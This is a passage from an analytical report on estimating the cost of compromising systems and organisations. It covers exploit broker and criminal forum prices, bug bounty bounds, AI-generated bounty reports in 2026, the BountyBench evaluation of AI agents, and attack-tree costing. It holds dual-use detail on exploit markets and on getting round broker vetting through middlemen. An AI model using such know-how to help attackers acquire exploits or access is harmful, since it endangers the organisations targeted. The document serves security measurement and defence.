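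A chain combines such components. In 2014 Netragard advertised an exclusive chain for $215,000 that attacked Flash and then used a modified version of the same privilege escalation exploit to escape the browser's sandbox. The broker reused this component in several products, which spread its cost but increased the risk that one patch would break them all. Hacking Team looked for a Firefox exploit partly to avoid exposing a privilege escalation exploit in every attack.

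Access to a target is the finished result of an attack, such as a monitored phone or an open mailbox. Leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, show that it charged state clients $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox. The client does not need to know whether i-Soon used a zero-day, an old flaw or a stolen password. A separate market sets prices for access to whole organisations.

TrendAI argues that exploits for "edge devices", the firewalls and routers between an organisation's network and the internet, are underpriced for the access they provide. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet device, a fiftieth of its lowest iPhone offer, although breaking into such a device may give an attacker access to an entire company. A likely explanation is that flaws in these devices are easier to find. If many researchers can supply an exploit, competition pushes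 its price towards the cost of developing it, however valuable it is to the buyer. Exploit prices may therefore be a better guide to the cost of breaking into edge devices than to the cost of breaking into iPhones.

### Spreading a chain over many targets

Suppose an agency pays $5 million for a chain of phone exploits and uses it against 250 people before the phone's maker fixes the flaws. The chain then costs $20,000 per target. If staff and servers add $5,000 per target, the full cost is $25,000 per target, or 0.5% of the chain's price.

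The number of targets depends partly on how the agency uses the chain. If each use has an independent probability q of exposing the flaws, the chain lasts 1/q uses on average. The long-run cost per target is about Pq + k, where P is the price of the chain and k is the running cost per target. The example above corresponds to a q of 0.4%. If careless use raised q to 2%, the average would fall to 50 targets and the cost would rise to $105,000 each.

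Spyware companies spread the cost further by serving many governments. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten iPhone or Android targets, according to a price list leaked in 2016. A new customer could hack ten phones for $1.15 million, less than Zerodium's $1.5 million offer that autumn for a single iPhone chain. Another 100 targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. Including installation, the average across all 110 targets was about $17,700.

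Phone unlocking became cheap in the same way. In 2018 police forces could buy GrayKey, a box that unlocks iPhones, for $15,000 with 300 unlocks included, or $50 per phone. Two years earlier the FBI had paid $900,000 to unlock one iPhone. The phones and software differed, but the price fell mainly because GrayKey's maker could spread its development costs over thousands of unlocks.

Exploits for edge devices can cost even less per victim. TrendAI describes campaigns that used one exploit against hundreds of organisations. At Crowdfense's price of $100,000, an exploit used on 200 victims costs $500 per victim.

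The price of a chain is therefore closer to an entry fee than to the cost of a single attack. If a security requirement specifies a budget of $1 million per operation, a newcomer would exceed it on the first attack, but an agency that already has the chain would spend far less than that on its next one.

### Criminal markets

Criminals mostly buy cheaper products. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian-language forum between 2010 and 2017 and found 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages for $100 to $8,000 each. Nearly all these prices were far below what Hacking Team was paying in the same years, mainly because Allodi counted only exploits for publicly known flaws. Zero-days were rare on the forum. One of 19 sampled advertisements claimed to offer one, and Allodi saw no evidence that it had sold.

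Renting exploits was cheaper than buying them. The median price of a stand-alone package, usually a single exploit, was $3,000. An exploit kit, a web server that attacks visitors with several exploits, typically contained seven exploits and rented for a median of $400 for up to a month. A criminal could therefore launch attacks for a few hundred dollars without owning an exploit, if some victims had not installed the fixes. Kit rents fell during the study, while prices for exploits bundled with malware rose.

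Buyers still want exploits for old flaws. Trend Micro's *AI時代に古い脆弱性のリスクが増大* (2026) found that 70% of the exploits buyers requested on criminal forums were for flaws more than two years old. In February 2026, more than 270,000 systems still had the same Windows flaw from 2020.

Zero-days now appear on criminal forums, at prices closer to the brokers'. Kaspersky's *half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024) counted 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. About half were for zero-days or very recent flaws. Kaspersky gives average prices of $100,000 for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on another machine over a network, and $60,000 for privilege escalation. But the averages come from just over 20 listings, about 4% of the total, and reflect asking prices in a market full of scams and repeated advertisements.

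The highest asking prices are especially doubtful. *Dark Deals* (Pavlovskaia and Belousov, 2024) describes a seller who asked $1.8 million in May 2024 for a zero-day in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Forum members questioned whether anyone would pay that, and the broker Crowdfense offers at most $300,000 for an Outlook exploit that runs code remotely. A seller with a working exploit might hope to get more from a criminal who expects a large theft, but an asking price six times the broker's maximum is weak evidence of what such an exploit sells for.

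Comparing advertisements for similar exploits is more informative. Pavlovskaia and Belousov found asking prices of $60,000 to $250,000 for zero-day privilege escalation exploits on Windows, but $500 to $10,000 when the flaw was already public. The lowest zero-day price was six times the highest price for a known flaw. Most of a zero-day's price is for secrecy and the lack of a fix, and an attacker doesn't need either if the target is slow to install updates.

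The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32% of them and the website software WordPress for 15%. Remote code execution made up 34% of the offers and privilege escalation 27%. Some deals closed in under six hours, whereas Hacking Team took three days to test its first purchase from Toropov.

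BI.ZONE also found that 77% of the flaws on offer never received a public description. This could mean that criminals held many working zero-days that the makers had not discovered, or equally that sellers had invented many of the flaws. The researchers did not confirm the sellers' claims, so the percentage doesn't show which explanation accounts for more of these flaws.

Asking prices from the same year raise a similar doubt. In May 2026 a seller wanted $105,000 for an exploit that supposedly took over default installations of WordPress, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). Crowdfense's list offers $500,000 for a WordPress exploit. Another seller asked $50,000 for an exploit that escalates privileges on Android. Brokers have historically priced such exploits at $100,000 to $500,000, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of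 a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026). Sellers with genuine exploits would seem to be giving up a lot of money at these prices. Perhaps the exploits did not work as described, the sellers could not deal safely with a broker that would want to know who they were, or the brokers rarely pay their listed prices.

### Who may buy

Crowdfense's list gives the prices at which it buys exploits. Its selling prices are private, so the list doesn't show what an attacker would pay. At the list prices, an OC4 operation, with RAND's budget ceiling of $10 million, could afford the most expensive iPhone chain, while an OC3 operation, with $1 million, could afford exploits for ten firewalls but no phone chain. Crowdfense also sells only to "selected institutional customers", which ForkLog says include the Five Eyes intelligence allies, other friendly governments and police forces, so a criminal group cannot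 buy from it even with $20 million.

Other sellers have also restricted who can buy from them. Zerodium sold to a small group of vetted clients, mainly intelligence services and police in NATO countries, and Operation Zero says its clients are Russian organisations. Two governments with equal budgets may therefore have access to different exploits. Hacking Team, a private company, faced similar restrictions because many suppliers would sell only to governments, and VUPEN reserved its iPhone exploits for certain customers. Hacking Team also found many prices too high, but a larger budget alone would not have given it access to every supplier's exploits.

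Brokers' vetting can be loose. Netragard claimed to serve only buyers in the United States, and according to emails from February 2015 about Luxembourg's wish to buy exploits, it would not sell outside the country. Yet Netragard knowingly sold to Hacking Team through an American intermediary, and by March 2015 it was willing to deal with Hacking Team directly. A buyer may be able to get around a broker's rules by paying a middleman. The middleman's fee then adds to the cost of the attack, and the buyer takes on the risk that the middleman is unreliable.

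An attacker whom brokers turn away can also hire researchers. Hacking Team recruited Eugene Ching at a conference in Singapore and agreed to pay his new company about $60,000 for a year's work. He delivered a Windows privilege escalation exploit about eight months after signing and received a bonus of about $20,000. The total, about $80,000, was less than the $95,000 that Vulnerabilities Brokerage International had wanted for a comparable exploit, but Hacking Team had to find someone able and willing to do the work and then wait for it. Criminal forums also screen newcomers, and Allodi needed about six months to build an identity credible enough to enter the one he studied.

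Exploits sometimes reach criminals without any vetting. In March 2026 Google's researchers reported on Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. According to ForkLog, a US defence contractor had probably written it. A group in China obtained the kit and used it to steal cryptocurrency from people who visited fake financial websites. In the same month, someone published the code of another iPhone hacking kit, DarkSword, on GitHub, where criminals could download it for free.

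## What can bug bounty payouts show about the cost of breaking a system?

Companies that run bug bounties publish the rewards they offer, and some publish how much they have paid, so bounties are easier to study than brokers' private sales. Schechter argued that a company could use rewards to put an upper and a lower bound on the cost of breaking a product. Buying an exploit gives a fairly good upper bound. The lower bound depends on nobody claiming a reward, which can happen for many reasons. Changes to several large programmes in 2026 made unclaimed rewards even harder to interpret.

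### Schechter's two bounds

Buying a single working exploit shows that a product's cost to break is at most the price paid. Suppose a software company offers $5,000 for an exploit for a rival's product, and a tester sells it one. A criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price, so the product's cost to break is at most $5,000. It is probably lower, since the tester presumably made a profit. The rival doesn't have to cooperate, so a company can test its competitors' products as well as its own.

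The same reasoning applies when attackers buy exploits. Hacking Team bought a Flash exploit from Toropov for $39,000 in April 2015, so breaking Flash then cost at most $39,000 for any buyer he would accept. Once the maker fixes the flaw, this upper bound applies only to attacks on users who haven't updated, unless an equally cheap flaw remains.

A price can also understate the cost of finding a flaw from scratch. If ten hobbyists each put in $2,000 worth of work and only one finds a flaw, the search cost $20,000, but the one who found it may be willing to sell for $5,000. The sale shows only what someone who already had the exploit would accept for it, and an attacker who had to hire similar people to find one should expect to spend $20,000.

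To establish a lower bound on the cost of breaking its product, a company can offer a standing reward for every new flaw and fix each one until reports stop. For example, the product might have five flaws, which would cost researchers $10,000, $20,000, $45,000, $70,000 and $120,000 to find and exploit. If the company offers $50,000 per flaw, researchers can profit from the first three. The company pays out $150,000, fixes those flaws and receives no more reports. It can then claim that its product costs at least $50,000 to break. The true figure is $70,000, the cost of the cheapest remaining flaw. If a rival's product has an upper bound of $5,000, the company has also shown that its own is harder to break.

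With this method, the company overpays for flaws that are easy to find. It spent $50,000 on one that cost $10,000 to find. Schechter therefore proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until someone claims it. If a second researcher could find the same flaw for $18,000, the researcher who can find it for $10,000 risks losing the reward by waiting for it to pass $18,000, so the company pays between $10,000 and $18,000.

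*Bug Auctions* (Ozment 2004) gives an example in which the reward starts at $250 and rises by $1 an hour. (The paper states the rate as $1 a day, but its sums use an hour.) After 32 days without a report, the reward is $1,018, and the company advertises that figure to customers. But unlike a fixed reward, a rising one gives researchers a reason to delay reporting. If a researcher has already found a flaw and is waiting for a larger reward, the cost to break could be well below $1,018.

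A researcher might also try to earn more than R by selling one exploit to several criminals. If R is $50,000 and five criminals pay $15,000 each, the researcher makes $75,000. Schechter answered that any of the five could then report the exploit to the company and make a $35,000 profit, so the company would still learn of the flaw. This works only if the company accepts anonymous reports. Ozment pointed out that the researcher could still collect the reward first and then sell the exploit to criminals for use until the fix comes out. To discourage this, Ozment suggested withholding part of the reward if attacks using the flaw appear before the fix.

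### Why a reward may go unclaimed

The lower bound assumes that anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward, R, will do so and report it. But a researcher who weighs costs against rewards will look only if the expected cost of finding a flaw is below pR, where p is the chance of collecting the reward. If p is 60%, a $50,000 reward has an expected value of $30,000, so a lack of reports suggests that finding a flaw costs at least $30,000 rather than $50,000.

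Competition and distrust both lower p. Apple pays only for the first complete report of a flaw, so a researcher who comes second gets nothing. A company could also save money by understating a flaw's severity or pretending someone else had already reported it. Ozment's version of the scheme relies on an independent party to judge reports and pay rewards, but most large companies judge reports themselves.

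A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a system is hard to break if few capable people are looking. Researchers may need weeks to learn how a product works before they can find anything, and may prefer to look elsewhere. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied more than 50,000 valid reports sent between 2014 and 2020 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. The median programme received four valid reports a month. After adjusting for other differences, programmes at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile.

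Sridhar and Ng think reports fall because researchers find the easy flaws first, which would mean the cost to break rises as a programme ages. But reports would also fall if researchers got bored and moved on, and then the cost to break might not have changed. The study did not measure how hard people were searching.

The company also has to fix flaws promptly. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. Until Apple fixes a flaw, anyone who knows about it can exploit it for less than the reward, however much it would cost to find another.

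Finally, a researcher may prefer a buyer who pays more than R. Schechter's resale argument then fails, because neither the researcher nor the buyer would gain by reporting the flaw. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the sectors they singled out. One explanation they consider is that criminals can easily make money from flaws in banks, so some researchers sell to them instead. Another is that banks have better security. The lower bound is meant to detect better security, but it would be unreliable if researchers were selling to criminals.

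### Do larger rewards bring more reports?

If researchers respond strongly to money, a large unclaimed reward is better evidence that flaws are expensive to find. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in rewards.

Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of reports to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, so doubling the bounty would bring only about half an extra report a month. They compared programmes across months, adjusting for age, industry and other factors. To separate cause from effect, they also used news of data breaches to predict when companies would start new programmes, and each programme's earlier response times to predict its later ones. But they used no such predictor for the size of the bounty, and they had no data on how serious the flaws were, which they say probably makes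 their estimate of the elasticity too low.

One study of bug bounties concluded that security researchers mostly care about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. A shortage of easily found flaws would produce the same result. The median bounty was only $367, so the study also doesn't show how researchers respond to rewards large enough to pay for months of work.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence on large rewards. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its maximum payment, from $31,337 to $101,010, for flaws in its most sensitive services, which it calls Tier 0. The paper compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using 957 flaws found by 487 people. It also checks two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

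| Type of flaw | Change in flaws reported per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | About +900% | About +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The Tier 0 percentages follow from other figures in the paper, which imply that researchers reported only six such flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. With so few flaws, the elasticity estimate is imprecise, but the jump is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two programmes showed no significant change. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and existing researchers shifted their efforts towards the most valuable flaws.

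Before July 2024, Google received about one Tier 0 report every three months. Many such flaws evidently remained for researchers who thought the search worthwhile, though an observer might have concluded from the few reports that they were nearly gone. This is consistent with Schechter's argument, because those flaws may have cost more to find than the old reward. But it does show that a lack of reports is no evidence of what a slightly richer attacker could find. At the new reward, more than three reports were still arriving each month, so Google could not claim a lower bound of $101,010 either.

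The maximum reward is also a poor guide to R. After the increase, Google paid an average of $4,175 per flaw, and about $13,000 for exceptionally good reports. Most flaws do not qualify for the maximum, and Google's reviewers reduce payments for attacks that are hard to carry out. A researcher who can't predict what a search will find has to plan around the likely payment.

### Apple's unclaimed awards

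Apple offers some of the largest bounties. In October 2025, it doubled its top award to $2 million, for a zero-click exploit chain like those that spyware companies use (Apple, 2025). Bonuses can raise the total above $5 million. By then, Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each, and several reports had earned $500,000.

Apple said that nobody had ever qualified for some of its awards. It had received no report of a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the feature that stops Macs from running untrusted software, although its bounty had covered Gatekeeper since 2020. It also said that nobody had demonstrated broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple now offers $100,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. These figures aren't yet lower bounds on the cost of the attacks, because the years without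 a report passed before Apple raised the awards. An attack on iCloud that cost $600,000 to develop, for example, could have been unprofitable to report until the new awards took effect in November 2025.

An unclaimed award from Apple would not mean that attackers lack iPhone exploits, because Apple says it sees spyware companies attack iPhones with exploit chains that "cost millions of dollars to develop". These companies could in principle offer their chains to Apple, but they can earn more by using one against many targets. Researchers with a chain to sell could also go to a broker. Crowdfense's listed offers start at $5 million, while Apple pays at most $2 million for an ordinary zero-click chain. Apple pays $5 million only if the chain also earns bonuses, such as the one for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with extra protection.

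Still, an award that stays unclaimed for years is some evidence that the system is expensive to break. Many researchers would rather see a flaw fixed than sell it to a government, even for less money, and if none of them has claimed the award, they evidently have not found a cheap way in. The evidence is stronger for a well-known target that many people study than for an obscure one that perhaps nobody has examined.

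Even a firm lower bound of $2 million would not show that iPhones are secure enough. Ozment suggested that a product can safely protect information whose total value across all users is no more than the unclaimed reward. Apple has over 2.35 billion active devices, so $2 million is less than a tenth of a cent per device. Ozment acknowledged that the information on any widely used product would almost certainly be worth more than the reward, and thought the bound was more useful for comparing products.

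### Scoring AI agents by bounties

Bounties can also be used to score AI systems. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. They gave AI agents three kinds of task: find a flaw without being told about it, exploit a flaw from a description, or fix one. To check that an agent had found a flaw, the researchers ran its exploit on the original software and on versions with known flaws fixed. An exploit that worked on the original but failed on a fixed version must have used the flaw that the fix removed. An agent could also pass by visibly damaging the system, for example by crashing the server.

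The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, succeeded on five of 40 tasks (12.5%). Bounties for those five flaws had totaled $3,720, and the agent's attempts at all 40 tasks cost about $123 in model usage. When agents had a description of the flaw, the best one exploited 67.5% of the flaws, and two agents each fixed 90%.

The bounties were about 30 times the agent's running costs, but that ratio would not hold in a real search. The agents searched only software that contained at least one flaw worth a bounty, while a bounty hunter may spend money on programs that contain none. Setting up each task also took people up to tens of hours. On the other hand, the test could miss new flaws that the researchers had not catalogued, and the models are now well over a year old.

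Zhang and colleagues also report that the eight agents together found $9,700 worth of flaws. This figure is the sum of the agents' separate totals, so a flaw that three agents found counts three times. A bounty reflects how much a company wanted to know about a flaw, which may have little to do with the cost of finding it. A flaw that is cheap to find in an important system can earn more than an obscure one that took a month to find, so a high BountyBench score does not by itself mean that an agent can do expensive work.

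### How AI reports changed bounty programmes in 2026

AI also made it cheap to write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and has a one in 200 chance of earning $1,000. Each report earns $5 on average, so the sender profits by submitting as many as possible. If checking each one takes $50 of an engineer's time, the company spends $10,000 on checking for every real flaw reported.

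This affected small projects early. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, complained in 2025 of "death by a thousand slops", and curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In April, the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, stopped taking submissions, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

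Google first tried to filter the reports by requiring stronger proof for some flaws in open-source software from March, such as a fix that the project had already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). That was not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own open-source products. It said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026). The programme, one of those that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw. It still accepts reports about Google's software supply chain, and Google plans to give an update in early 2027.

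A paused programme offers no reward, so a lack of reports is no longer evidence of what it costs to break the system. A researcher who spends $500 finding a flaw has no reason to report it beyond goodwill or reputation. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google spent much of the year promoting its AI tools for finding flaws. If those tools work well, the cost of breaking the software may have risen during the pause, but outsiders can't use the bounty to check.

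Apple kept its rewards but limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* reports that Apple introduced the limit in June and confirmed it to the *Financial Times* in early August. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days, although they can ask for a higher limit. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Apple has not disclosed the limit's size.

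The limit soon blocked a serious report. Bynario, a start-up with seven employees, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). It also had an exploit that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but could not submit it because it had already reached its limit with five reports that year. Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* asked about the case. Without that publicity, an observer counting reports might have concluded that Bynario stopped at five because it had run out of flaws to find.

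GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, cut its public rewards. From 27 July it paid a fixed $10,000 for a critical flaw, which had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, and at most half the old rate for less serious flaws. Researchers invited to a separate programme can still earn $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub (2026) cited a growing queue of reports as a reason for the change.

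The cost to break a system is the lowest cost for anyone, so GitHub's public programme can now support a lower bound of at most $10,000 for a critical flaw. If the invited researchers find nothing when offered $30,000, that shows only that flaws are expensive for them to find, because someone outside the group may know a cheaper method. In May, Google also cut payouts for its Chrome browser, while raising the top Android award to $1.5 million, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026). The smaller Chrome rewards give a weaker lower bound even if Chrome is as hard to break as before.

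The queues also weaken the bound, because real flaws stay unfixed while engineers work through false reports. Schechter's method requires valid reports to stop, but many of the reports are valid, and AI is helping researchers find more flaws. Apple's iOS 26.6 update, for example, fixed almost 90 flaws, and Apple credited AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI with helping to find some of them.

The upper bound holds despite all these changes. If a company pays $10,000 for a working exploit, someone was willing to sell one at that price, however many other reports the company rejected.

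Companies could restore the lower bound by making false reports expensive to send or easy to reject. Ozment describes a scheme that would do both by charging a fee for each report and requiring a working exploit. In the example above, a $20 fee that the company refunds for valid reports would turn an average profit of $4 per report into a loss of about $16. A researcher whose reports are valid nine times out of ten would lose an average of only $2 per report in fees.

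Apple can already check some exploits automatically. Its software contains hidden "target flags" that a researcher can capture only by gaining a particular level of control. If someone repeatedly sends invalid reports, Apple normally stops processing their reports for 180 days, but it makes an exception if they capture the relevant flag. If Apple also exempted reports with a captured flag from its limit, anyone with a working exploit could submit it at once. An unclaimed award would then be better evidence of a high cost than it was before 2026, because AI lets many more people look for flaws.

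## How is the cost of compromising a whole organisation estimated?

An attacker who wants a company's customer database usually needs more than an exploit. Somebody has to find a way into the network, locate the database, copy it without setting off alarms and run the servers that receive the copy. i-Soon, the Chinese contractor that charged state clients per mailbox, employed different people for such jobs. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of eight i-Soon staff describes teams that broke into computers, a team that supported the infrastructure, and a research centre. i-Soon boasted of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but it also relied on emails that tricked people into giving up their passwords. Its rules barred staff from sending these in batches and required them to chat with a target before sending a link, which takes working hours rather than exploits.

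Keeping access can also cost far more than gaining it. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, charged about €9,000 for each successful infection but €3 million for an add-on that keeps the spyware on the phone, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

### Adding up the steps

An attack tree breaks a goal into steps and alternatives until each part is small enough to price. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. These are alternatives, so the cost of opening the safe is the cost of the cheapest one. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both getting the owner to say it and overhearing it, so the costs of those two steps are added together.

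The same two rules apply to a company. In this invented example, attackers want to copy a customer database and know of three routes to it. The labour is three people for three months, at $50,000 each.

| Route | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A: break in from outside | $500,000 exploit chain, $150,000 labour | $650,000 |
| B: start from purchased access | $10,000 access, $100,000 exploit, $150,000 labour | $260,000 |
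| C: bribe an administrator | $300,000 bribe | $300,000 |

Route B is the cheapest, so the cost to compromise the company is $260,000. Doubling the cost of the exploit chain in Route A would not change this figure. Closing Route B would raise it by only $40,000, because the attackers could switch to the bribe. The same is true of Schneier's safe. For an attacker without special equipment, the cheapest way in is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten them.

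Analysts can work up from the bottom of the tree, without listing every complete attack, because adding a shared cost and then choosing the cheapest option gives the same answer as choosing first and adding afterwards. Mauw and Oostdijk set out this property formally in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. Routes A and B share the $150,000 of labour, so an analyst can compare their other costs, $500,000 and $110,000, and add the labour to the smaller figure. But this method counts a component every time it appears in the tree. If one $100,000 exploit works at two stages of the same attack, the estimate includes $200,000 for it, although the attacker only has to buy it once.

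If a tree is missing a route, it may overstate the cost to compromise but can't understate it, because the missing route might be the cheapest. Schneier advised giving the tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this for months if necessary, but admitted that an analyst may still forget an attack. For example, the laboratories that approved payment terminals overlooked the paperclip attack.

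### Attempts that fail

The totals above are for a single attempt. Dividing each total by the route's chance of success gives the expected cost of succeeding, if attempts are independent and the attacker can repeat them. Suppose Route A works 80% of the time, Route B 50% and Route C 75%. The expected costs are then $812,500, $520,000 and $400,000, so Route C, the bribe, becomes the cheapest.

Simple division overstates the cost if the attacker can reuse something from a failed attempt. An attacker on Route B who keeps the $100,000 exploit pays $160,000 for each later attempt. Two attempts, the average number needed, then cost $420,000 instead of $520,000.

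Dividing the cost per attempt by the chance of success can also make a route look possible for a rich attacker when it may not be possible at all. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006) analysed a software company that feared a competitor would steal its code. They based the example on a real company but changed all the numbers. The last column of the table shows the result of the division.

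| Way to steal the code | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | $101,000 | 45% | $224,000 |
| Network attack | $11,000 | 0.27% | $4.1 million |
| Bribing a programmer | $1 million | 9% | $11.1 million |

The network attack is the cheapest to try, but Buldas and colleagues put the chance that the company's system contains an exploitable bug at only 0.6%, so the attack is very unlikely to succeed. If there is a bug, each attempt works 45% of the time, and a success costs about $24,000 on average. If there is no bug, every attempt fails, however many the attacker pays for, so the $4.1 million figure is wrong in either case.

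Detection breaks the rule in a different way, because a failed attempt may lead the defender to close the route. Suppose that six in ten failures on Route B have this effect. An attempt then has a 50% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of ending the attacker's use of the route, and a 20% chance of failing unnoticed. The first attempt costs $260,000. Budgeting another $160,000 for a second raises the overall chance of success from 50% to only 60%. Even with unlimited money, an attacker who uses only Route B has just a 62.5% chance of success. The analyst therefore has to report the chance of success at a given budget, or add the cost of switching to another route.

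### What access costs

Some inputs to the estimate have market prices. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others, who may use it to steal data or demand a ransom. Access to a company's network mostly costs between $100 and $10,000, according to Positive Technologies research reported in CNews' *доступ к инфраструктуре компаний на теневом рынке можно купить за 100$* (July 2026). The price depends mainly on the company's size and revenue, and to some extent on its industry. Sellers usually offer access to small organisations in bulk, so the figures rarely include them. The same firm found that 62% of advertisements for network access had asking prices below $1,000, according to TahawulTech.

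Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives a much higher average asking price of $113,275 across five forums in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. But Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. The average on the other, an invitation-only forum called RAMP, was about $6,400. Among the forums already in the sample, asking prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums. These differences suggest that the fortyfold rise in the overall average reflects the choice of forums more than an increase in the cost of access.

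In the invented example, the choice between the two sources hardly matters at the lower end of access prices. If access costs between $100 and $10,000, Route B costs $250,100 to $260,000. It remains the cheapest single attempt until access costs $50,000. At Rapid7's average access price, Route B would cost about $363,000, and the bribe would be the cheapest.

Within the usual price range, the kind of access an attacker buys affects the estimate more than the price of that access. Of the listings that Rapid7 sorted by privilege, 43% offered an ordinary user's account on the company's network and 32% offered a domain administrator's account, which typically controls most of the network's computers. An attacker who buys a domain administrator's account may not need the $100,000 exploit. Without the exploit, Route B would cost $160,000.

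These prices only apply to organisations to which someone is already selling access. Rapid7 counted 530 sale threads in six months, which would cover a very small share of the world's organisations. A criminal who will rob any suitable company can choose from those on offer, but a spy who needs access to one particular ministry probably has to pay somebody to break in.

### What a chosen target costs

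i-Soon's prices are a better guide to the cost of attacking a chosen target. Its fee of $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox was for successful hacks, and it charged extra for analysing the contents. A firm that charges only for successes has to recover the cost of its failures too. In 2017, for example, i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none of them. Its price per mailbox is therefore closer to an expected cost of success than to the cost of one attempt.

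The price i-Soon charged for a mailbox is a poor measure of what the mailbox cost to hack. i-Soon gained access to about 200 email addresses at once by breaking into the mail server of an American religious organisation. At its usual prices, these would have been worth $2 million to $15 million if clients had wanted them all, but the break-in presumably cost far less. Criminals advertise hacking of corporate email accounts from $200, according to TahawulTech, which is a fiftieth of i-Soon's lowest price. However, the cheapest offers probably cover the easiest accounts, and some may be scams.

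Documents leaked from i-Soon in 2024 give prices for larger targets. The company earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy and less for data from other ministries, according to SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*. Dark Reading's *iSoon contractor helps the PRC hack foreign governments companies* reports prices of $15,000 for access to a website of Vietnam's traffic police and up to $278,000 for some personal information from social media. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* describes the documents as confirmed to be genuine, though SentinelOne initially treated their authenticity as undecided.

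i-Soon's client paid $55,000 for a whole ministry's data, about half of what the broker Crowdfense offers for a single firewall exploit. Cheap labour may be part of the reason. SentinelOne describes i-Soon as a company that competed for low-value contracts and had employees who complained about their pay. i-Soon could also use the same tools on many targets. For a client it was willing to serve, $55,000 is an upper bound on the cost of getting that data, much as an exploit's sale price is an upper bound on the cost of breaking a product. This bound may not apply to a criminal group, which could not assume that i-Soon would take the job.

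Governments can also buy ready-made operations against phones. In one leaked offer, the Predator spyware was priced at €16 million (about $17.5 million at the time) for unlimited infections, with ten phones under surveillance at any time. Candiru, a rival spyware firm, proposed a project at the same price. Both prices exceed the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, although a government could use either system for many investigations.

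A company can test its defences by hiring a red team, a group that attacks it with permission. If the team copies the database for a fee of $120,000, the cost to compromise is at most about $120,000 for an attacker with the same skills and information. A real attacker might spend more to avoid prison, which the red team does not risk. But the team would probably not bribe or threaten anyone, so it may miss the cheapest route. If the team fails, the company learns little about what a different team or a larger budget could achieve.

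Red teams seldom estimate the cost of compromising a whole organisation. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, surveyed ways of measuring security and found that research on red teams and penetration tests produces lists of weaknesses rather than comparable numbers. They also surveyed models that express security in dollars, and concluded that the main drawback of these models, including their own, is that accurate inputs are hard to find. They recommend checking which inputs affect the result most, which few of the studies had done.

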